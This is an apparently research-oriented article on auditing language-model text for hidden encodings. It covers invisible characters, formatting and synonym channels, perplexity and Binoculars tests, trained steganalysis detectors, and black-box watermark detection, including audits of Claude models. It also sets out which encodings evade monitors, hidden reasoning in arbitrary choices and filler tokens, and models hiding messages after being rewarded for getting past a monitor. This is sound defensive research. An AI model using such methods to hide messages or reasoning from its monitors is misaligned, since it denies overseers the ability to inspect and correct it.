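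Small changes by the sender could also defeat a test. Faber's version of the model-based channel did not refit its curve, and its corrected conditional entropy was too high instead of too low. Fitting the curve only to delays under one second brought the score down towards the harmless range, and the detection rate dropped. Another variant, designed to evade entropy tests, repeats one of every two delays twice. The repeats make the traffic more predictable but take up half the packets. No test fully met Faber's standard against this variant.

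Flagging any traffic that looks unusual overall, instead of choosing a single statistic, can produce mostly false alarms. *Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels* (Iglesias Vázquez, Annessi and Zseby, 2017) tested this approach with eight covert channels and real traffic from an Internet backbone. It described each connection by features such as its number of distinct delays and how well the delays compress, then ranked connections by how far they stood out from harmless ones. Three of the four ranking methods did little better than chance. The fourth had an AUROC of 0.96, but only 28% of its top-ranked connections were covert, because harmless traffic takes so many forms that some of it looks more unusual than the covert traffic.

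Training on known channels worked better. A decision tree detected 93% of covert connections when tested on the same eight channels it was trained on. Detection fell to 80% when Iglesias Vázquez and colleagues added two new channels, which accounted for 154 of the roughly 240 misses. The false-alarm rate was low, at 0.18%, but if one connection in 10,000 were covert, only about 4% of alarms would be correct. The task may also have been easier because the covert connections were much longer, with a median of 1,774 packets compared with 23 for harmless ones, and packet count was among the most useful features.

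### What carries over to text

A test can detect a hidden message only through properties of normal output that the encoder failed to copy, so an auditor of text should use both first-order and sequential statistics. Suppose the model that hides one bit per list by choosing hyphens or asterisks normally uses each style half the time, but repeats the previous list's style 90% of the time. An encrypted message would also produce half hyphens and half asterisks, so counting styles would not reveal it. But the style would repeat only half the time, raising the conditional entropy from 0.47 bits to 1. Each list would supply 0.74 bits of evidence on average, so about 14 lists would give ten bits.

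Bin width is also a problem for model outputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible pairs, too many to estimate their frequencies from a few transcripts. Grouping tokens into classes such as nouns and verbs makes the order measurable, but an encoder that chooses between "big" and "large" doesn't change the sequence of classes, much as JitterBug's delays rarely moved an interval into a different bin. Shuffling harmless transcripts, as Gianvecchio and Wang shuffled traffic, is an easy way to check whether a sequential statistic responds to order.

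Text has a far richer baseline than network traffic, however. A network monitor has to estimate how each delay depends on the one before from a sample of a few thousand. An auditor with the model's weights and the prompt can compute the probability of every token given all the text before it, so tests based on surprisal or perplexity need no bins or small-sample corrections. Text also normally arrives exactly as the sender wrote it, so jitter doesn't blur the small differences that a fine-grained test relies on.

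The richer baseline also helps the sender. Gianvecchio and Wang assumed that a timing channel must change the entropy of the original traffic, except in simple processes where each delay is independent of the rest. A replay channel would have to replay longer stretches of real traffic to copy its order, and would then carry much less data. But a sender who knows a language model's probabilities can use a distribution-preserving encoding, which copies both frequencies and order without losing capacity. Combining the two kinds of statistic therefore does not help detect it.

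## Testing text for hidden encodings

An auditor can start with tests that take seconds, such as listing the characters in a reply, and then move on to tests that need a scoring model or a collection of known encodings. None of these tests can catch a distribution-preserving encoding, but many encodings are much cruder.

### Characters, spaces and formatting

The easiest test to run checks for characters that readers can't see. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) built an encoding that writes a zero-width space for a 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for a 1, just before the last punctuation mark of a reply. With an invisible marker at each end, an eight-bit message adds ten characters, and the reply looks the same on screen. A simple scanner flagged all 160 replies that contained such a message and none of the 160 that didn't.

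The scanner would do worse on other texts that contain unusual characters for innocent reasons. Ordinary Persian spelling puts a zero-width non-joiner inside many words, and a similar character holds some emoji together. Training can also produce odd characters, such as the narrow no-break spaces from OpenAI's models. Position usually helps to distinguish these cases from hidden encodings. A single invisible character between two letters is normal in Persian, but a run of ten before a full stop has no ordinary use in any language.

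Visible formatting can carry a message too. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) tried encodings based on capital letters, bold or italic type, line breaks and the number of spaces between words. GPT-5-mini, used as a monitor, rated most of these as inconspicuous. A program that counts double spaces would immediately find the encoding based on spaces between words. It should count only those between two words of the same sentence, because indented code contains runs of spaces, some people type two spaces after a full stop, and two spaces at the end of a line mark a line break in Markdown formatting.

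Models struggle to use these encodings unless they are trained to. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked models to hide digits in double spaces or zero-width characters, and every model he screened failed. Schulz and colleagues trained five models on a whitespace encoding, and all five learned to hide given values with 95% accuracy within 300 to 1,900 training steps. A message in the spacing is therefore more likely to come from special training, or from software that edits the model's replies, than from an ordinary model following a prompt.

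### Word choice

Near-synonyms can also carry a message if the sender and receiver share a codebook in which, say, "start" means 0 and "begin" means 1. The test compares how often each word in a pair appears with its baseline frequency. Suppose a model normally writes "start" 80% of the time where either word would fit. An encrypted message would lower that to 50%, and each use of either word would provide 0.32 bits of evidence on average, so ten bits would take about 31 uses.

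A single reply rarely contains enough encoded bits to test. In Dimgba and Williams's synonym encoding, a reply carried only one to four bits, and 52 of 160 replies had no usable synonym pair. At that rate, an auditor would need to pool 8 to 31 replies. The auditor also has to guess the codebook, and testing 1,000 candidate pairs requires a much stricter threshold for each.

Many harmless things change word choice. A formal prompt makes "begin" more common, and a model often repeats a word the user has just used. The baseline should therefore come from the same prompts, or the auditor should use the model's own probabilities for the two words at each position.

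Counting the first letters of sentences takes just as little computation. In Karpov's main encoding, every sentence starts with S, C, P, A, B, T, D, M, R or F, and each letter stands for a digit. A monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not notice the encoding when it read the replies. If 55% of ordinary sentences start with one of these letters, eight in a row would do so by chance only 0.8% of the time, so a simple count might catch it. But the count would also flag a reply that keeps starting sentences with "The".

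### Perplexity and the Binoculars score

Perplexity rises when an encoder often forces unusual tokens. Dimgba and Williams's token-choice encoding, for example, uses a secret key at each step to split the eight most probable tokens into two groups. It must then choose from the group that matches the next bit of the hidden message, even if a token in the other group is much more probable.

Synonym encodings hardly affect perplexity. In the "start" and "begin" example, encoding raises the expected surprisal by 0.6 bits per choice, so three choices would add 1.8 bits to a reply. If each token's surprisal has a standard deviation of 2 bits, the total for an ordinary 256-token reply has a standard deviation of about 32 bits.

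Names, quotations, a change of temperature or an unusual subject can also alter perplexity. An auditor who scores a reply without its prompt will find an answer about an odd topic surprising even if it is the obvious answer. The Binoculars score, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024 to detect AI-written text, tries to correct for this by using two scoring models, $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{Binoculars score}=\frac{\text{average surprisal of the text under }A}{\text{average cross-entropy between }A\text{ and }B}$$

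The cross-entropy at each position is $B$'s average surprisal for a next token sampled from $A$. It is high where many continuations are plausible, so the score compares the text's actual surprisal with the surprisal expected in context.

If $A$ and $B$ were the same model, the cross-entropy would equal the entropy. In the four-token example, ordinary sampling would then score 1.00 on average, as would a distribution-preserving encoding. The crude encoder that uses only "all" and "the" would score 0.79, and ordinary sampling at temperature 0.5 would score 0.85. A low score can therefore result from some encodings or from a routine change in temperature.

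### A significant result and a weak test

*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) tested the Binoculars score on an encoding that hides bits as colors. Each of eight colors stands for three bits, and Claude Sonnet 4 rewrites a sentence to suggest the right color without naming it. To suggest red, "months of effort" might become "months of bloodshed and effort". In 300 texts of one to six sentences, taken from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a second model identified the right color for 95.7% of sentences.

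Shportko then had a language model paraphrase the encoded texts and scored both versions. The encoded texts averaged 1.649 and the paraphrases 1.338. A paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, gave $t=5.11$ and a p-value of about 0.0000006.

Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the difference in averages. But $t$ grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so it says little about whether the score can identify a single encoded text. Dividing by $\sqrt{300}$ gives the size of the effect:

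$$\frac{5.11}{\sqrt{300}}\approx 0.30$$

The average difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small. With 30 pairs, the same effect would give a $t$ of about 1.6, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Only 63.3% of pairs moved in the expected direction, so an auditor who had both versions of a text and picked the higher-scoring one as the encoded one would be wrong more than a third of the time.

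An auditor usually has only one version of a text, and so needs a score threshold for flagging it. Under a normal approximation with equal spreads, a threshold that flags 1% of paraphrases lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. The same threshold lies 2.03 standard deviations above the average for encoded texts, so the test would catch about 2% of them. The encoded scores varied more than the paraphrase scores, with a standard deviation of 1.230 against 0.728, and using those figures raises the detection rate to about 13%. Even at that rate, if one text in 10,000 carried a message, only about one in 770 flagged texts would contain one.

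Both percentages are rough because the scores don't follow a bell curve. One encoded text scored 14.649, more than ten standard deviations above the average. Since no paraphrase scored above 5.595, this text alone accounts for at least 9% of the average difference.

A bigger problem is that Shportko compared the encoded texts with paraphrases of them and did not report scores for the original sentences. Language models tend to write predictable prose, so paraphrasing might lower the score of almost any text, with or without a message. The paraphrases also still carried some of the message, since the decoder identified the right color for 54.8% of sentences, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. A better control would be to have the same model rewrite the same sentences with a vivid noun that encodes nothing. If those scored as high as the encoded texts, vivid writing would explain the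 high scores.

Shportko also cites his earlier experiment in which acrostics, messages spelled out in initial letters, changed the Binoculars score by 2.23 standard deviations. If scores are equally spread for texts with and without acrostics, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 46% of the acrostic texts. So the score may help detect encodings that severely restrict word choice.

### Does a payload have to make text more complex?

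Shportko also offers a theorem that would explain why such tests should work. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. Let $M_1$ be the cover text, $P$ the hidden message or payload, $M_2$ the text that carries it, and $n$ the combined length of the two texts. The theorem states that if $M_1$ and $M_2$ have the same meaning, then

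$$K(M_2)\ge K(M_1)+K(P)-O(\log n)$$

If this were right, any substantial payload would make the text more complex, however cleverly the encoder spread it out.

The theorem is false as stated because its definition of equal meaning is too loose. Two texts have the same meaning if a short program of fixed length can produce either one from some description $S$. But $S can contain both texts, so any two texts qualify. An encoder that discards the cover text and outputs the payload is a counterexample. The receiver can still read the payload, and the definition still counts the output as equal in meaning to the cover text, but the output's complexity is only $K(P)$.

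The proof avoids this counterexample through an invalid step, from the fact that $S$ yields $M_2$ to the claim that a short program can recover $S$ from $M_2$. A book yields its first sentence, for example, but no one can recover the book from that sentence. Even if the step were valid, the definition treats the two texts alike, so a short program would also have to be able to recover $S$ from $M_1$. The original text would then determine the payload up to a constant number of bits, because a short program could go from $M_1$ to $S$, then to $M_2$, and then to the payload. But the proof also assumes that $M_1$ reveals nothing about $P$. Both can be true only if $K(P)$ is at most a constant, which makes the payload trivial.

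A narrower version does hold. If the receiver can recover both the payload and the exact original text from $M_2$, and the two are independent, then $M_2$ must contain the information in both. The invisible-character encoding is an example, because deleting the extra characters restores the original reply. But a receiver generally can't recover the original wording from a paraphrase, and there is no original when a model writes a message directly into a new reply.

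A text generally has to be at least about as complex as the payload it carries, but ordinary text may already be complex enough. Replacing the sampler's random numbers with an encrypted message need not make the text any more complex.

To link complexity to the Binoculars score, Shportko also assumes that a good scoring model's average surprisal is close to the complexity per token for every text. This assumption fails for pseudo-random numbers. A short program can generate a million of them from a small seed, so their complexity per token is low, but a language model assigns each one high surprisal.

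### Trained detectors

Linguistic steganalysis is the search for hidden messages in text. Most recent methods train a classifier on examples with and without messages. Dimgba and Williams trained a simple classifier on 17 features. Ten came from two small scoring models and included perplexity, the variance of token log probabilities and the share of very improbable tokens. The rest compared the two models' scores or checked the reply's meaning. Each test used a topic absent from training. The table gives results for 104 replies and three encoded versions of each, with the invisible-character scanner running alongside the classifier.

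| Type of reply | Flagged at the strict threshold | Flagged at the lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Token choice | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 1 of 104 | 72 of 104 |
| No message | 1 of 104 | 35 of 104 |

At the strict threshold, the detector flagged as many harmless replies as synonym messages, so an alarm was not evidence of a synonym message. At the lenient threshold, an alarm was about twice as likely for a synonym message as for a harmless reply. The detector worked much better on token choice, where the encoding affects every word.

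The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of messages it caught with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.893. That is only slightly above the 0.857 it would have scored by flagging every reply, because three-quarters of the test replies carried a message. Most of the classifier's performance also came from the less demanding test before it. The ten features based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.891 on their own, and adding the other seven raised this only to 0.897.

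Dimgba and Williams point out that detecting AI-written text is a different problem from detecting hidden encodings. AI-text detectors distinguish human writing from machine writing, while a steganalyst may have to distinguish two replies from the same model, only one of which hides a message. High accuracy on the first task doesn't guarantee any accuracy on the second.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* lists four methods that leave the distribution unchanged at each step, including Discop, and two provably secure methods that change it slightly. A classifier should do no better than guessing against a method like Discop. If it clearly does better, the auditor should suspect a faulty implementation or an accidental difference between the two sets of texts, such as length or topic.

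Implementation faults are plausible because the receiver's software may split the text into different tokens than the sender's model did. A model might write "under" and "stand" as separate tokens, while the receiver's software reads "understand" as one, so the receiver decodes the wrong bits. Several published remedies avoid this error but change the distribution, so they may leave a trace. According to the survey, achieving an unchanged distribution and perfect decoding with little computation is still an open problem. An auditor who has the recorded tokens could split the text into tokens again and check how often the result differs. If it sometimes differs for ordinary samples but never for a suspect's texts, the sender may be avoiding ambiguous tokens, though software that standardizes tokens before recording them would have the same effect.

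A trained detector also depends heavily on its training data. Dimgba and Williams note that accuracy falls when the test texts come from a different domain. Their experiment changed the topic but kept the same two writing models and the same encodings, so it doesn't show how the detector would do on a third model. New encodings can lower the detection rate, as new channels did for the decision tree trained on network traffic. A new model version or writing style can cause false alarms, because the classifier may flag anything unlike its harmless examples.

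The survey also gives reasons to doubt claims that a scheme evades detection. It covers 60 detection methods, few of which use large language models, and researchers evaluate these methods mostly on film reviews, tweets and news. The five detectors most often used to test new hiding schemes date from 2019 and 2020. Evading them is weak evidence that a scheme would also evade an auditor who has the model's weights.

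Fine-tuning also makes hidden encodings harder to detect. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) found that fine-tuned models can carry payloads while their perplexity and KL divergence stay within the normal ranges for fine-tuning.

### How well current models can hide things

The value of these tests depends partly on what models can do without outside software. Hiding a message it already has is much easier for a model than hidden reasoning, which requires working through a problem in text that appears to be about something else. Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. They cite earlier experiments in which models began hiding messages when reinforcement learning rewarded them for getting past a monitor. Experiments on current models mostly measure ability, because the models were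 instructed or trained to hide something.

Karpov tested 34 models on hiding number sequences in the first letters of sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 encoded eight single digits perfectly. When the sequences could include longer numbers, it got 54% of four-digit sequences exactly right, and no model got a whole sequence right at 16 digits or more. A low score can reflect refusal rather than inability. GPT-5.2 refused in words but still produced part of the encoding in 6 of 644 trials.

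The models did much worse at hidden reasoning. Karpov gave five models problems that they could usually solve by writing out the steps but not by answering at once. For comparison, the models also wrote 400 full stops before answering, which gave them extra computation but no place to record their steps. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to solve 128 problems with hidden reasoning that it solved with full stops, and it solved none with hidden reasoning that it failed to solve with full stops. None of the five models did better with hidden reasoning than with full stops.

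Schulz and colleagues found the same gap after training. Within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, a Qwen model learned to hide given values in the formatting of its answers. When it also had to compute the values, its encoding accuracy was only 69% after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. Training directly on correct examples taught some models to do both, but it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as teaching them to hide a given message.

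One important exception was a packing puzzle in which the model tries several combinations of items and reports the best one. Which combinations it tries first is arbitrary, so including or leaving out an item can record one bit of a hidden calculation. GPT-5.5 needed only instructions and examples to do this. It tracked a hidden yes-or-no value through 24 steps and got the final answer right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered without any reasoning. A larger Qwen model, given a description of the encoding in its prompt, learned to use it correctly when training rewarded only the final answer.

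Auditors should pay particular attention to arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code or the order in which a model tries solutions. Models often have strong habits in such choices. If a model that normally tries the cheapest item first starts choosing without a pattern, the order of its attempts may be a better test for a hidden encoding than the perplexity of the whole transcript.

Newer models may be better at inventing encodings. *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* (Loupia, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.1 hid phrases in pictures without being told how. In one picture of a lake at night, the height of each star stood for a letter. GPT-6 Astra decoded 44 of 50 such pictures, although the two models shared no key. The experiment used images, not text, but it shows that one model can work out another's scheme without prior agreement.

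### Reasoning that never appears in the text

A model may also not need to hide its reasoning in text, because it can do some reasoning without writing it down. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models meaningless filler, such as a fixed list of animal names, before they answered. Many models' scores improved, by up to 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task. The filler was the same for every question, so no one could learn anything about the calculation from its characters, word counts or perplexity.

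Models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction, in the base model, which is the model before it learns to act as an assistant. Since developers train base models to predict text well, unwritten reasoning is likely to improve further, and it leaves nothing in the text for any of these tests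 to detect.

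## Testing a model by querying it: what watermark detection shows

Tests for hidden messages are hard to evaluate on real-world texts because nobody knows which texts contain one. A watermark is also a hidden signal, but it is easier to study because the researcher who adds it knows which texts contain it and can try to detect it both with and without the secret key.

### Counting green tokens

The best-known text watermark is the red-green scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Before the model picks a token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into green and red parts. It then adds a fixed amount, $\delta$, to the score of every green token. "The" may be green after one word and red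 after another, so the watermark doesn't favor the same words throughout a text.

With $\delta=2$, the odds of a green token rise about sevenfold. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and all tokens are otherwise equally likely, the chance of a green token rises from 25% to 71%.

A detector with the key recreates every split and counts the green tokens. If a text has $n$ tokens, $G$ of them green, and a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green at each step, the test statistic is

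$$z=\frac{G-\gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The statistic $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the green-token count exceeds the count expected in unmarked text. For 200 tokens and $\gamma=0.25$, the expected count is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.1. If the detector finds 80 green tokens, $z$ is 4.9, and the bell curve gives a p-value of about 0.5 in a million. The bell curve is inaccurate this far from the average, and an exact calculation gives 2.2 in a million. Either figure is strong evidence of a watermark if the auditor tested only one key.

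Now suppose the auditor knows the scheme but not the key, and tries a million keys on the same text. Even if the text has no watermark, about two of those keys should produce 80 or more green tokens, and the chance that at least one does is 89%. Correcting for these multiple tests takes little extra evidence. If the auditor raises the threshold from 80 green tokens to 87, the chance that any of the million keys reaches it by luck is only about 1%. An auditor who tries many possible codebooks on a suspect text can make the same kind of correction if they count how many they tried.

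### Predictable and repeated text

Predictable text leaves little room for a watermark, as it does for any hidden message. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and happens to be red, adding 2 to the score of every other token only lowers its probability to 0.93. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Principia" in the title of Newton's most famous work, which only "Mathematica" can follow. Code often has the same problem.

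If only 40 of the 200 tokens are open choices and the rest are fixed, the expected number of green tokens is about 68, compared with 142 if all 200 were open, and $z$ falls from 15 to 3.

Predictable text mostly causes missed watermarks, but repetition can cause false alarms because a repeated pair of tokens always gets the same color. A 200-token text that repeats one ten-token phrase twenty times has only about ten independent colors. It reaches 80 green tokens if at least four of those ten are green, which happens by chance 22% of the time. Detectors can largely avoid this by counting each distinct pair once.

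Editing also weakens the signal. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector for OpenAI's watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). A large drop is plausible because changing one token can also change the colors of those after it. In a scheme where each token's color depends on the four tokens before it, randomly changing a quarter of the tokens would leave only 24% of tokens unchanged and preceded by four unchanged tokens.

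Even so, the key makes false alarms much easier to control. Zhao and colleagues note that programs that detect AI-written text without using a watermark rarely have error rates below one in 1,000 and can't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate. With the key, the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the random way the software assigns colors. The threshold can therefore be set for a false-alarm rate of one in a million without first collecting millions of unwatermarked texts, provided the detector handles repetition correctly.

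### Three tests without the key

Like an auditor looking for covert behavior, Gloaguen and colleagues had no key. They could only send prompts and read replies, so they designed a test for each of three families of watermark.

The test for red-green watermarks looks for a bias that depends on the most recent tokens. A typical prompt asks the model to complete "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The auditor uses ten openings, such as "I bought" and "I ate", and nine different digits, and collects 100 replies to each of the 90 combinations. The digit should have little effect on an ordinary model's choice of fruit, but in a watermarked model the run of digits determines which fruits are green, so one digit may make "plums" less common after all ten openings.

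The auditor arranges the results in a grid with a row for each opening and a column for each digit. Each cell holds the log-odds of the model's favorite fruit. The auditor flags cells that are unusually high or low for their row, counts the flags in each column, and subtracts the smallest count from the largest. If one digit suppresses plums after every opening and another has no effect, the difference is 10. A permutation test with 10,000 shuffles of the cells gives the p-value.

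The second family draws its random numbers from a fixed secret list and starts each reply at a random place in it. Because it reuses this list, a prompt can have no more distinct replies than the list has starting places. Gloaguen and colleagues asked for 1,000 stories that began "This is the story of" and compared the first 50 tokens of each. With 256 starting places, about 251 of the stories should be distinct, and with 2,048 places, about 791. A model without a watermark should produce 1,000 distinct stories, but it could still test positive if it always tells much the same story. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore compared 75 tokens for Claude 3, whose replies were less varied.

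The third test targets watermarks that store recent contexts in a cache. These watermarks switch off when a context recurs, so that they don't keep favoring the same word. The auditor asks the model to repeat a random string and then choose between two fruits. When the auditor sends this prompt repeatedly, the context is already in the cache, so the replies show the model's ordinary preference. Once the cache has cleared, sending the prompt again shows the watermarked preference. The test compares how often the model picks a given fruit under each condition, using 75 replies for each.

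The table gives median p-values for the model Mistral 7B, with costs at GPT-4o's prices in November 2024.

| What the test looks for | Replies used | p-value with the matching watermark | p-value with no watermark | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias that depends on context | 9,000 | under 0.001 | 1.00 | $2.43 |
| Too few distinct replies | 1,000 | $4\times10^{-105}$ (256 places), $2\times10^{-6}$ (2,048 places) | 0.94 | $0.28 |
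| Difference between cached and fresh contexts | 150 | $6\times10^{-27}$ to 0.002 | 0.57 | $0.10 |

Across seven models, the tests gave a median p-value below 0.05 only when the model carried a watermark from the family being tested for. The red-green test missed the watermark in two of eight settings on Qwen2-7B, where the median p-values were 0.12 and 0.18.

But an auditor may run a test only once, and medians don't show how much single runs vary. At the 5% threshold, the red-green test detected one weak watermark on Llama 2 13B in only 54% of runs. The cache test flagged an unwatermarked Llama 2 70B in 10% of runs at one temperature, twice the intended false positive rate.

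Gloaguen and colleagues also tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. All nine p-values were above 0.13, so they found no evidence of a watermark. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because all three companies have since introduced text watermarks.

### SynthID-Text and the watermarks in use now

Google DeepMind has watermarked Gemini's text with its SynthID system since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026). An EU requirement to mark AI-generated content took effect for new models on August 2, 2026, and other companies began watermarking too. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text worldwide. By early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarks for models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. OpenAI calls its system textGrain. Customers outside the EU can opt in through the API, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts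 text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026).

SynthID-Text chooses tokens by tournament, as *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) explains. The software computes a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate token from a secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate itself. With one key, it draws two candidates from the ordinary next-token distribution and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. With more keys, it draws more candidates and compares the winners in further rounds.

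In the four-token example, suppose only "the" scores 1 in a certain context. It wins whenever at least one of the two candidates is "the", which raises its probability from 0.33 to 0.55. In another context, only "all" might score 1, and the probability of "the" would fall to 0.18. The probability of "the" averaged over all possible keys is still 0.33. A detector with the key averages the scores of the tokens in a text. The average should be about one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

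Short texts contain too few word choices for watermark detection to work well. In Every's illustration, eight of the 55 words in a paragraph could easily have been different, and seven of those eight match the key. An unmarked paragraph would match at least that well about 3.5% of the time.

A detected watermark also doesn't prove that the model composed the text. Anthropic points out that someone may have asked Claude only to translate or proofread it. Few outsiders can check a text for a watermark, since Anthropic's detector is in private preview and OpenAI is also giving researchers access first, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Google released a public SynthID detector worldwide in October 2026, but *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a tool for images and videos.

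### Why querying finds what reading misses

Someone who only reads watermarked text sees most contexts once. In the example above, they might see "the" in one context and "all" in the other, and neither choice is surprising. An auditor who can query the model can ask for 100 replies in each context. "The" should then appear about 55 times in one and 18 times in the other, a difference of almost six standard errors.

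SynthID-Text thus preserves the distribution only for a single reply, on average over keys, and falls short of formal undetectability.

Choosing the prompt matters as much as repeating it. A list of four fruits creates an open choice at a known place in the reply, whereas ordinary prose might not offer a comparable choice for hundreds of tokens. The auditor also changes only the digits, so topic, style and temperature can't explain a difference between columns.

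The test is also more powerful because its hypothesis is narrow. It gives a positive result only when the same digit shifts the choice after many different openings, so a general preference for plums, or a preference for plums after "I ate", doesn't trigger it. A test for anything unusual would flag both of these harmless preferences.

Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked Google's Gemma 7B with SynthID-Text and confirmed that the red-green test detects the watermark, with a median p-value that rounded to zero. The only change they had to make to the test was to match the length of the run of digits to the number of previous tokens that the watermark uses. If the run is longer, the context just before the fruit is the same as the context one token earlier, and SynthID-Text does not apply the watermark when a context repeats.

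### An audit of Claude

A commercial model with a known watermark is a much harder case. In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran the red-green test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked. None of the ten versions of the test detected anything.

Desyatirikov found a possible reason by experimenting on a small Qwen model. The standard SynthID-Text software starts each reply with an empty record of past contexts, but a small change makes it also record the contexts in the prompt. The auditor's prompt contains "3333", so when the model copies those digits, the changed software treats the context as a repeat and doesn't apply the watermark. On the small model, this raised the p-value from 0.0005 to 1, even though the watermark was still active elsewhere in the text, and extra queries would not have helped. Anthropic has not disclosed whether Claude's watermark works this way.

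Attempts to fix the test caused false alarms. One version described the digits in words, as in "twelve copies of digit 3", instead of writing them out in the prompt. It flagged the Qwen model even without a watermark ($p=0.0007$), because mentioning a digit changed which fruit the model preferred. Another version compared two lines within a reply, one with a repeated context and one with a fresh one. It worked on the small model but also flagged Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had not yet listed as watermarked. Claude's choice of fruit on the first line, before any context could repeat, had depended on whether the prompt asked for the same digits or different ones.

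The final version gives the model a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits and asks it to write the number without spaces, so the unspaced number first appears in the reply. Nine variants of the number differ only in the last digit. The table shows how much the share of replies naming the model's favorite fruit varied with that digit, after adjusting for the opening words.

| Model | September 2026 | November 2026 |
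|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57 points (marked) | not retested |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 points (not marked) | 47 points (marked) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 points (not marked) | 13 points (marked) |

The planned test gave a p-value of 0.0005 for Fable and 1 for each of the other two models. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the number of refusals in the first round ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. Selective refusals could have created the pattern, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance.

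By November, Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as watermarked too. Sonnet 5 refused none of the same prompts and now showed a shift almost as large as Fable's. The effects of the digits also closely followed the same pattern (a correlation of 0.86). Two newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, showed the pattern as well.

The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence of a watermark than the original difference between Fable and related models. An unwatermarked Qwen model had a shift of 59 points under the same test, so a large shift can come from a model's natural preference. A natural preference wouldn't explain why Sonnet 5 changed between September and November, although Anthropic could have changed something else about the model. The Haiku 4.5 result remains unexplained. Anthropic warns that its watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings, but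 Desyatirikov used the defaults.

An auditor who could switch the watermark on and off would avoid much of this uncertainty. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes that the provider keep its key secret but let a trusted auditor request text with and without the watermark.

### From watermarks to covert messages

A model that hides messages has no such switch, and the auditor probably doesn't know its scheme. Each of the three tests checks for one specific weakness, so a model that hides a message in the first letters of its sentences could pass all of them.

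A watermark is also unusually consistent, because the same key produces the same bias whenever a context recurs, but a hidden message can change from one reply to the next. Suppose a model reveals whether a customer's account number is odd or even by starting lists with hyphens or asterisks. An auditor could send the same prompt 100 times with an odd number and 100 times with an even one, and the difference would be obvious. If the model encrypts the answer differently each time, however, both sets will contain about half hyphens and half asterisks, and the comparison will show no difference.

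The tests can work even when the watermark is applied inconsistently. When Gloaguen and colleagues turned the watermark off for every second query, the red-green test still detected it easily. The test for too few distinct replies was more fragile. Switching off the watermark at a random 5% of tokens raised that test's p-value for the longer secret list to 0.65, because only about 8% of 50-token replies are then watermarked throughout.

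Rarer behavior is harder to find. If the software in the tournament example applied its bias to only one reply in ten, the gap between the two contexts would shrink from 37 percentage points to 3.7, and measuring it equally well would take roughly 100 times as many replies. Even that might not be enough, since natural differences between prompts don't shrink as the sample grows. In Desyatirikov's experiments with a one-key watermark on the small Qwen model, raising the number of replies per prompt from 100 to 1,000 increased the detection rate only from 7% to 13%.

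The auditor also has to choose prompts that bring out the behavior. Software around the model applies the watermark, and it normally treats a strange request about fruit and repeated digits like any other. A model that hides messages only when it handles confidential data would not hide one in its answer to that request. It might also recognize the request as a test.

A successful test may still reveal little about any one transcript. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes watermarks that are deliberately too weak to identify a single text but strong enough to estimate how many texts in a large collection are marked. Similarly, thousands of queries might show that a model's word choices depend on a secret without showing which of its past replies revealed the secret.

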